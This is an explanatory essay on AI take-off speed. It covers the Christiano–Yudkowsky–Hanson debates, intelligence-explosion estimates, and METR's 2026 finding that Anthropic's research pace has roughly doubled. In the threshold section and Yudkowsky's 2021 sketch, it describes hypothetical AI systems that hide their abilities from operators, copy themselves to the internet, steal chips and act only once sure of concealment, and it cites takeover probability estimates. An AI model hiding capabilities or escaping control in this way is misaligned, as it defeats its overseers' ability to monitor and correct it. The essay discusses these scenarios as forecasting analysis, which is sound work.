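The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It measures the time between a machine with roughly human general intelligence and one that far exceeds it. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, a fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The two-year example is moderate, as are most of the forecasts people now debate.

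In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano defines a take-off as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The definition depends on the order of the two doublings, not their dates, so a slow take-off could start next year and a fast one in 2080.

In a "slow" take-off in Christiano's sense, world output doubles in four years, which requires growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Even in the boom after the Second World War, it grew by about 5% a year and took about 14 years to double. A slow take-off would therefore be almost four times as fast as the best decades on record, and growth would then speed up further.

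Here are two imaginary economies that both go from 3% growth to 100% growth in five years:

| Year | Growth in economy A | Growth in economy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 12% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Between the start of year 2 and the end of year 5, economy A grows 2.2-fold, so its take-off is slow. Economy B grows 1.4-fold over the same years, so its take-off is fast. People in economy A would have had three or four very strange years to notice what was coming, and people in economy B would have had about one.

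Tom Davidson measures take-off speed as the time between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports his estimate of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year after that. Davidson's model estimates how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, AI would need to do all jobs than to do 20% of them. It then estimates how quickly rising investment and AI's own help with research would provide that increase.

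That forecast is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but whether it is slow or fast by Christiano's test depends on how soon businesses use AI, even if AI's capabilities improve on the same schedule. If businesses used AI as soon as it could do the work, output would probably double during those three or four years, and the take-off would be slow. If laws, habits and a shortage of robots delayed its use until it was superhuman, output might stay near its old trend and then double within a year, and the take-off would be fast.

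Other writers call a take-off fast if it is discontinuous, meaning that capability leaps far ahead of its earlier trend without passing through the levels in between. This is a different question from how long the take-off lasts, since even the system that doubles every hour grows continuously. Alexander compares Davidson's forecast to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous.

The word "slow" is itself disputed. Christiano wrote that a slow take-off means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems transform the world before superintelligence arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous in a line-by-line discussion of Christiano's essay in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). For a given date of superintelligence, a slow take-off does mean more change beforehand. But people who hold the slow view usually expect superintelligence later,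 so they expect the largest changes later too.

### Arguments for a fast take-off

The case for a fast take-off combines several premises, and a person can accept one without the others:

- AI that improves AI speeds up its own improvement.
- Once one AI system can do a job, a company can run many copies of it immediately.
- The chips to run those copies already exist.
- Somewhere on the way there is a threshold, and a small improvement past it has a huge effect.

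The loop was central to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the debate's iconic status among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own design could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else, even if it began as one project among many. People have never been able to redesign themselves this way, since they can't read their own source code or run experiments on copies of themselves.

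In 2021 he sketched how it might happen inside a company. Staff use an AI to help build smaller AIs. They then run its successor on itself, which produces a system that is much better at rebuilding AIs. The excited staff give that system ten times the computing power. The resulting system is general enough to understand that it should hide its abilities, so it copies itself to the internet, steals chips and keeps improving out of sight.

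Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possible story, meant as a counterexample to the rule that smooth progress in design must bring smooth effects. The story works as a counterexample, but it gives no reason to think events are likely to go this way, and it leaves out the training runs and experiments that could take months.

The second premise is about copying. A person takes decades to become a researcher, while a company can start another copy of a model in moments. GovAI estimates how many copies OpenAI could run. The company has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten.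 By comparison, the leading companies employ a few thousand researchers.

The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would devote all of its capacity for running models to it, leaving none for customers. The 20 million copies of one system may well have the same ideas. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on an economics blog, mentions a detailed argument by the writer Ramez Naam that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

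The workforce would also keep growing. GovAI cites a finding that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, the same budget would pay for 100 times as many copies after eight months to two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Part of the fall in price, however, comes from cheaper hardware rather than better software.

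The original argument about spare hardware was that chips would pile up before anyone wrote the right software, so the first capable AI could spread across all of them at once. Christiano usually replies that companies won't leave chips idle, because slightly worse AI will already be using them. He has been right so far, since AI companies now complain that they have too few chips.

But a company can still move chips from one use to another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and ten of them raised the choice between serving customers and speeding up a company's own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A company that believed this could speed up its research a lot within a week by turning customers away, but it would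 lose the income that pays for its next chips. A start-up founder thought companies wouldn't hold back their best models for long because they need to show investors growing revenue.

### Thresholds, and what happened to the apes

Yudkowsky puts the most weight on thresholds. The first nuclear reactor was very nearly self-sustaining an hour before it became so, and its builders had run earlier piles that produced hardly any net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but those prototypes did not fly at a fifth of its speed. He grants that one can always find some step that was continuous, but denies that the effects on the world have to be continuous too.

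One of his examples concerns an AI that hides what it is doing from its operators. A system that can conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions expects to be caught and does nothing, while one that is nearly certain it can conceal everything acts. The second system may be only slightly more capable than the first and may come only hours later, but the operators would see no smaller rebellion beforehand to warn them.

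The most discussed threshold is the one between apes and humans. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically similar and diverged quickly in evolutionary terms, yet only humans build nuclear plants. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of debates that Yudkowsky's institute published, describes the inference from this that intelligence may have a "secret sauce". If it does, an AI project that finds it could go from ape-like to human-like usefulness in one step, and then continue beyond it.

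Christiano answers that natural selection favored chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in forests, never for engineering. Their lack of engineering skill therefore doesn't show that a slightly simpler brain than ours must be useless at it. AI companies do select for usefulness and would notice and sell a system half as useful as a person, so usefulness should climb steadily.

Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI could be different, not what its curve would look like. Evolution changes few genes at a time. Since humans gained so many abilities at once, some small change to a brain must make it much more general, and an AI developer could stumble on one too. Christiano's reply doesn't rule this out. But human evolution is only one case, and Chollet's point about language and accumulated knowledge applies to it too.

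Language models have so far developed as Christiano described, becoming useful to paying customers while still much worse than people at planning and judgement. Yudkowsky observed in 2021 that GPT-3 was broad and shallow, and more general than an animal with a comparably simple brain would be. He thought deeper generality could still emerge before the shallow kind had changed the economy. Five years later, AI has had no clear effect on world output, so it is still uncertain which will happen first.

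In a lecture reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano said that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, similarly argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many easy gains left for something with enough persistence.

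If Christiano is right about October, steady progress in ability led to a sudden change in results once models became good enough for open problems. That is much closer to the threshold Yudkowsky described than to the smooth climb in Christiano's 2018 essay. The comparison has limits, some of which Christiano named. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and, unlike a proof, requires experiments that use a lot of computing power.

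### Arguments for a slow take-off

Christiano's main argument also has premises that one can check separately:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much.
3. So the world will already have changed radically when the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argued that the whole disagreement is about the period before very powerful AI exists. He accepted that superintelligence would be overwhelming, but he expected AI that could raise world growth to 50% a year to come years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

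Yudkowsky accepts the first premise, at least in some sense, and rejects the second. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth of the transactions. These are good examples of winner-takes-all markets, where a small lead brings nearly all the customers, but they are weaker evidence about technology, because a bookshop with 95% of Bezos's ideas could still sell books. The second premise holds where half a solution has some value, as with translation or programming, and fails where it has none, as with a reactor that can't sustain its reaction.

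His other objection is that the economy responds too slowly for a slightly worse AI to have a visible effect on it. He wrote that by 2021 scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. He therefore expects world output to grow by perhaps 5% a year until an AI no longer needs anyone's permission, and then everyone to die within seconds. By Christiano's test that is a fast take-off, even if AI had improved perfectly smoothly in the laboratory.

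A second argument, made by Hanson in the 2008 debate, is that innovation consists of many small improvements, each worth little without the rest, spread over many firms that trade with and copy one another. One project would therefore struggle to outgrow the world, just as no single workshop outgrew the rest of the economy in the industrial revolution. Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains in software, which now looks less likely than it did in 2008.

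Robin Hanson estimated from the pattern of earlier transitions, to farming and then to industry, that the next one could have the economy doubling in weeks or months. But he denied that one AI in one place would get far ahead of everyone else.

AI development so far falls somewhere between the two positions. A few very large companies, with thousands of researchers and enormous budgets, build the leading models, but their rivals catch up quickly. GovAI cites a 2026 finding that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. How much this short lag supports Hanson's position depends on the speed of progress. If AI research sped up tenfold and the lag stayed at four months, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

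The last argument is that large jumps have a low base rate in the history of technology. Most measures of performance, from the speed of ships to the price of computing, improved in many modest steps, so someone who predicts a jump in AI needs a reason to expect an exception. The standard exception is the atomic bomb; the one that destroyed Hiroshima released more than 3,000 times as much energy for its weight as ordinary explosive.

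Yudkowsky's own example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which broke the earlier trend in playing strength with only a few new ideas. Both examples are compatible with a base rate of rare jumps, which is a better guide to how surprised we should be than to what will happen. The base rate also covers only discontinuity, not duration, so an AI could still improve in a thousand modest steps within a month.

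Sceptics now tend to base their arguments on costs. According to Noahpinion, Naam argues that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and that faster progress will need exponentially more chips and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. These arguments don't depend on Hanson's claim that improvements are dispersed. If the arguments are right, the loop could be slow even inside a single company.

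### How long a take-off might last

Most published estimates describe a software intelligence explosion and measure time from the point when AI has fully automated AI research. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made one of the fullest in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ran a model of research many times with different values for three uncertain quantities: how much research speeds up as soon as AI takes it over, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software can improve. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

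GovAI's newer calculation uses central estimates from three areas of AI research, which average 1.40 for the benefit of extra research labour (λ) and 1.01 for the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β). The difference is 0.39, so each time software doubles in efficiency, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

For progress to become ten times as fast, software has to double about eight and a half times. GovAI calculates that this would take about 17 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

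The first year would look almost ordinary, with software doubling fewer than four times, about 1.4 years' worth of progress at the present rate. The next five months would bring more doublings than that whole year. An observer who judged the take-off by its first year would make the same error as the hourly observer.

Small changes in the difference between λ and β have a large effect:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
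|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 0.2 | 87% | 31 months |
| 0.1 | 93% | 5 years |
| 0 | 100% | never |

The published ranges for two of the three areas include values at which progress would slow down instead. GovAI also leaves out shortages of chips and data, which would lengthen the time. But it assumes the first doubling would take as long as a doubling takes today, which leaves out any immediate speed-up from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers. Including that speed-up would shorten the time. Davidson and Houlden treat it as a separate unknown.

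*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several colleagues, presents a faster scenario. In it, AI agents substantially speed up the search for better algorithms by the middle of 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. The group estimated such dates by taking the time people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next and dividing it by the speed-up that AI would give at that stage. If people needed 15 years and AI made research 25 times as fast, the step would take about seven months. Both numbers are guesses about things nobody has observed, so the reliability of the result depends on the group's judgement.

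In November 2026, after METR reported on Anthropic's progress, the same group revised its forecasts. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that all of the group's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected the superhuman researcher around 2030. thezvi puts the chance that it arrives in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warns that some people are overreacting.

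The two milestones can't be far apart if both might well fall within thirteen months. But inferring the length of a take-off from forecast dates requires care. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an interview with Patel (2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, differed mainly on whether better software alone could produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it over 50%. Those figures depend on both how soon AI will take over the research and how fast progress would be afterwards. Someone could agree with Kokotajlo about the speed and with Erdil about the timing.

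Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a related trap to Patel in August 2026. His median date for the full automation of AI research was around 2030 or 2031, and his median for AI that beats all humans at their jobs was around 2033. Subtracting suggests a take-off of two or three years, yet he expected the second milestone probably within a year of the first. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Imagine three equally likely futures:

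| Future | Research automated | AI beats all humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| B | 2031 | 2036 | 5 years |
| C | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |

The median dates for the two milestones are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, but the median gap between them is one year. The two figures differ because the future with the median date for the first milestone isn't the one with the median date for the second.

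### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company. Nine were academics, most of them doctoral students, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading companies.

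The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had published on self-improving AI or came through personal recommendations. Company researchers know more about what the newest systems can do, but they also have more reason to believe in them. The interviewers' definition may also have made the answers less clear. They described each AI as developing the next one "faster and better than the last time" and called the result exponential growth, although a loop that keeps getting faster can outpace any exponential.

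In a small 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI experts on the panel gave about a 20% chance that progress would speed up enough by 2029 to fit three years' worth into one. Both studies predate the 2026 results that led several forecasters to bring their dates forward.

### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano was one of those forecasters. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He meant systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

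*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes any probability of a takeover as a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to consult.

thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his reasons for the change. Christiano said that his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress. Two recent developments had moved him: how well AI now does at research in mathematics and computer science, and the reports from Anthropic and METR on the company's rate of progress. The blogger finds the world that Christiano describes remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

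That is mostly right. Christiano still expects automated research to drive the acceleration, and he had never ruled out a fast take-off. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave it about a one-in-three chance at the time of his debate with Yudkowsky. His new estimate is the same number, but the two aren't comparable, because the old one was about the order of two economic doublings and the new one is about a date.

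The new dates count against his 2018 conclusion, however. Suppose superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and world output doubles over the following year. For the take-off to count as slow, output would have to double in the four years before that. Three of those years have already passed with growth of about 3% a year, so the economy would have to grow by 83% in the fourth. The most alarming future in Christiano's forecast would therefore almost certainly be a fast take-off by his own test, unless superintelligence took several years to noticeably affect world output.

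## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Christiano changed his forecast partly because of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR examined whether the company's models are improving faster than they used to, and whether AI is the cause. It answered "probably yes" to both questions, with wide margins of error. People disagree about how much a doubled pace at one company proves, and about what would follow if the doubling is real.

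### Eleven weeks of access

METR had access to Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes the list of what the company provided, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, staff numbers, the computing power used in training, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

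METR's main result is that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means the company made about two years' worth of progress in one.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate.

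A one-time jump and a lasting change of rate are easy to confuse at first. Suppose an index has been gaining 15 points a year. It will be up 20 points after eight months if it jumps by 10 and then keeps gaining 15 a year, or if its rate doubles to 30 a year. After two years, it will be up 40 points in the first case and 60 in the second. The newer internal models made a lasting change of rate look more likely than a single jump, but they cover only a few months.

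The 1.9 also depends on choices in the analysis:

| Version of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

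The first figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the figure that includes other companies' models comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval, and the bottom of the range corresponds to almost no change.

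Two further problems could make the acceleration look larger than it is. First, the index consists mostly of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. Second, the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If its normal pace was 20% higher than in those years, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

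METR also lists reasons the figure could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. METR takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, thezvi writes, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding.

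### The case that public data show no acceleration

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026, before METR's report, that public data show no acceleration. Epoch AI's public index gives his argument some support, because its highest score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. The clearest change in speed in Epoch AI's curve fits came with the reasoning models of 2024, well before the period METR is concerned with.

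Naam and METR could both be right about their own data. Naam couldn't see the internal models, and METR studied one company, whereas the highest public score belongs to whichever company is ahead. Suppose the leading score rises by 15 points a year, and a company that is 10 points behind catches up in one year. That company gains 25 points, about 1.7 times the leader's gain, even though the leader hasn't sped up. After that, it will slow to 15 points a year unless it pulls ahead.

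Catching up may be part of what happened at Anthropic. That would fit METR's worry about a slow earlier period, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. But a ratio of 1.4 is still an acceleration, and catching up can't explain a lasting rise in Anthropic's pace after it has reached the front.

Totals can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. This looks faster than exponential, but OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic's share of revenue grew, even if neither company's growth sped up.

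Companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing ones make up more of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, which is growth of 3.6-fold, 4.8-fold and 6.7-fold. As the faster company comes to dominate the total, growth approaches tenfold a year.

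Public data are a poor test of both Naam's claim and METR's. If companies keep their newest models internal for months, a real acceleration will show up late in the data. When the lead passes from one company to another, the data can also show a false acceleration or hide a real one.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's rough guess, according to Infobae, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that AI supplies 80% of the increase, and that without its help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

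METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, when the company credited the gains it could identify to human research. One employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

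Many sceptics attribute the acceleration to computing power instead. METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and it had figures on this for many kinds of training. Outsiders can't check this evidence, but it is stronger than any they can offer.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 estimates, gives a more specific version of the argument about computing power. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

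A small part of a budget can grow much faster than the whole, but only for a while. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold, its share rises to 3%, 11% and then 37%. In the fourth year it would need more than all of the company's training compute, so its growth has to slow down.

That argument concerns the faster pace since 2024, but METR found a further increase after October 2025. The essay's prediction could still come true. If Anthropic's pace falls back during 2027 while its models keep helping with research, METR will probably have given AI too much credit.

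The two explanations also overlap, because AI agents run on chips. A company that spends more on agents gets more research from them, so some of what METR credits to AI is also a result of spending. METR rules out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that doesn't rule out spending on computing as a whole.

In August, AI did 26% of the research and development at Anthropic with only high-level supervision. If it had done that part instantly and helped with nothing else, the work as a whole could have become at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. So if AI accounts for most of a doubling in speed, much of its contribution must come from helping people with the other 74%. That agrees with METR's finding that AI works mainly as an assistant.

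The work people still have to do limits how much an AI assistant can speed up research. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

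Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's own survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two figures can differ because someone who makes a chart in a third of the time may not need three charts.

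Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain should mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with AI or with technical staff who had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, which was written a few months before METR's assessment, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be that useful at the time.

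Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies researchers' total output more than doubled, though this is a personal opinion that others at METR dispute.

A common economic formula shows how eight times as much code can yield a little over twice the output. If coding contributes a share s of a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s, which is 2 if s is one-third and about 2.8 if s is one-half. The formula treats each line of new code as equal in value to the old, but models may write longer programs for the same job.

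Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. She takes the doubled pace as given and works backward in three steps, estimating that AI must have made the researchers about ten times faster.

Better software and more computing power both contribute to AI progress. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple its earlier rate. If software had instead contributed two-thirds of the original total, it would need to progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

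Second, finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, which makes the speed of software progress proportional to the square root of each. Doubling that speed by adding only labour therefore takes four times as much, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in the number of researchers and in computing power made up for this. The human workforce hasn't started growing faster, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months at that pace, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold.

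She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. The match is less impressive once METR's uncertainty is included, because almost any answer from the staff would have fallen within the resulting range. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast and software used to contribute half of it, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of about 2.6. If progress is three times as fast, they give a speed-up of 25.

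The second step also depends on how well labour can replace computing power. This square-root rule has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, labour alone could at most have doubled the speed of software research, not tripled it. So if METR is right about the cause, its result is some evidence against the most pessimistic views of how much a shortage of computing power limits research, unless Anthropic also had much more computing power for experiments.

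### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's public statements have moved in the same direction as METR's estimate, but more slowly. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the company might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

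KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The phrase "not yet 2" is literally true of 1.97, but a reader would probably have assumed a smaller number.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses the number two as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

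Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in early November, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. She thinks METR's evidence shows that the company has already met it. The benchmark data can't settle this, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well above and below two. But the policy also covers acceleration that the company expects, so the company doesn't have to wait for a precise measurement.

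ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the response of Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the danger METR is worried about.

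This difficulty is real, and McCandlish acknowledged the trade-off, but it applies much more to methods than to results. To follow the pace, outsiders mostly need to know when each model reached the staff and how it scored on the index, which would reveal little about how to build it.

Outsiders know less about OpenAI than about Anthropic, the only company METR's assessment covers. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but a target date doesn't show whether AI is already speeding up the company's work.

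### How the choice of curve decides the forecast

Suppose AI progress at Anthropic now runs at twice its old pace. If that pace holds, the next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace instead doubles every six months, it will rise from two to eight times the old pace over the year, and the year will bring 2 × (4 − 1) / ln 4, or about 4.3 years' worth. The table compares the two cases.

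| Time from now | Progress at a constant pace | Progress if the pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 years' worth | 0.6 years' worth |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 24 months | 4.0 | 21.6 |

Both forecasts start from the same measurement, but the constant-pace forecast assumes that the past year's acceleration was a single event, while the other assumes that it will continue.

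METR's 1.9 is also an average over a year, so it doesn't show the pace at the end of that year. Three different paths would give the same average. The pace could have jumped to 1.9 and stayed there, in which case the next year would bring 1.9 years' worth of progress. It could have risen linearly from 1.0 to 2.8, and if that trend continued, the next year would bring 3.7 years' worth. Or it could have risen exponentially from 1.0 to about 3.2, and the same trend would then bring about 6.1. Distinguishing them would require several measurements within the year, and METR had only a handful of recent models.

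Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. If staff now do a year's work in a month, they should soon be able to do it in less. She calls this a reasonable default expectation and says that, read naively, the report implies much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

If the pace of AI progress keeps doubling, the distance to superintelligence affects its arrival date less than one might expect. If superintelligence is four years away at the old pace, it arrives in two years at a constant pace twice as fast. If the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles every six months, it arrives in about eleven and a half months. For a distance of ten years at the old pace, the constant pace takes five years and the doubling pace takes about 18 months. A forecaster who expects the pace to keep doubling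 can therefore be badly wrong about the distance and still expect superintelligence soon, without the accurate estimate that a constant-pace forecast requires.

The extrapolation assumes that the doubled pace is real and mostly due to AI, and that gains on easily graded tasks carry over to work that is hard to grade, such as choosing research directions. METR's evidence supports the first assumption better than the second.

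The main assumption, however, is that AI's help will grow faster than the research gets harder, and measuring current speed can't establish this. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, roughly calculated that the feedback over the past two years was large but too weak to sustain itself. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view changed several times as it received more information. The finding is still some evidence against a bottleneck, because METR had data in which some bottlenecks might have appeared. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR tested for them.

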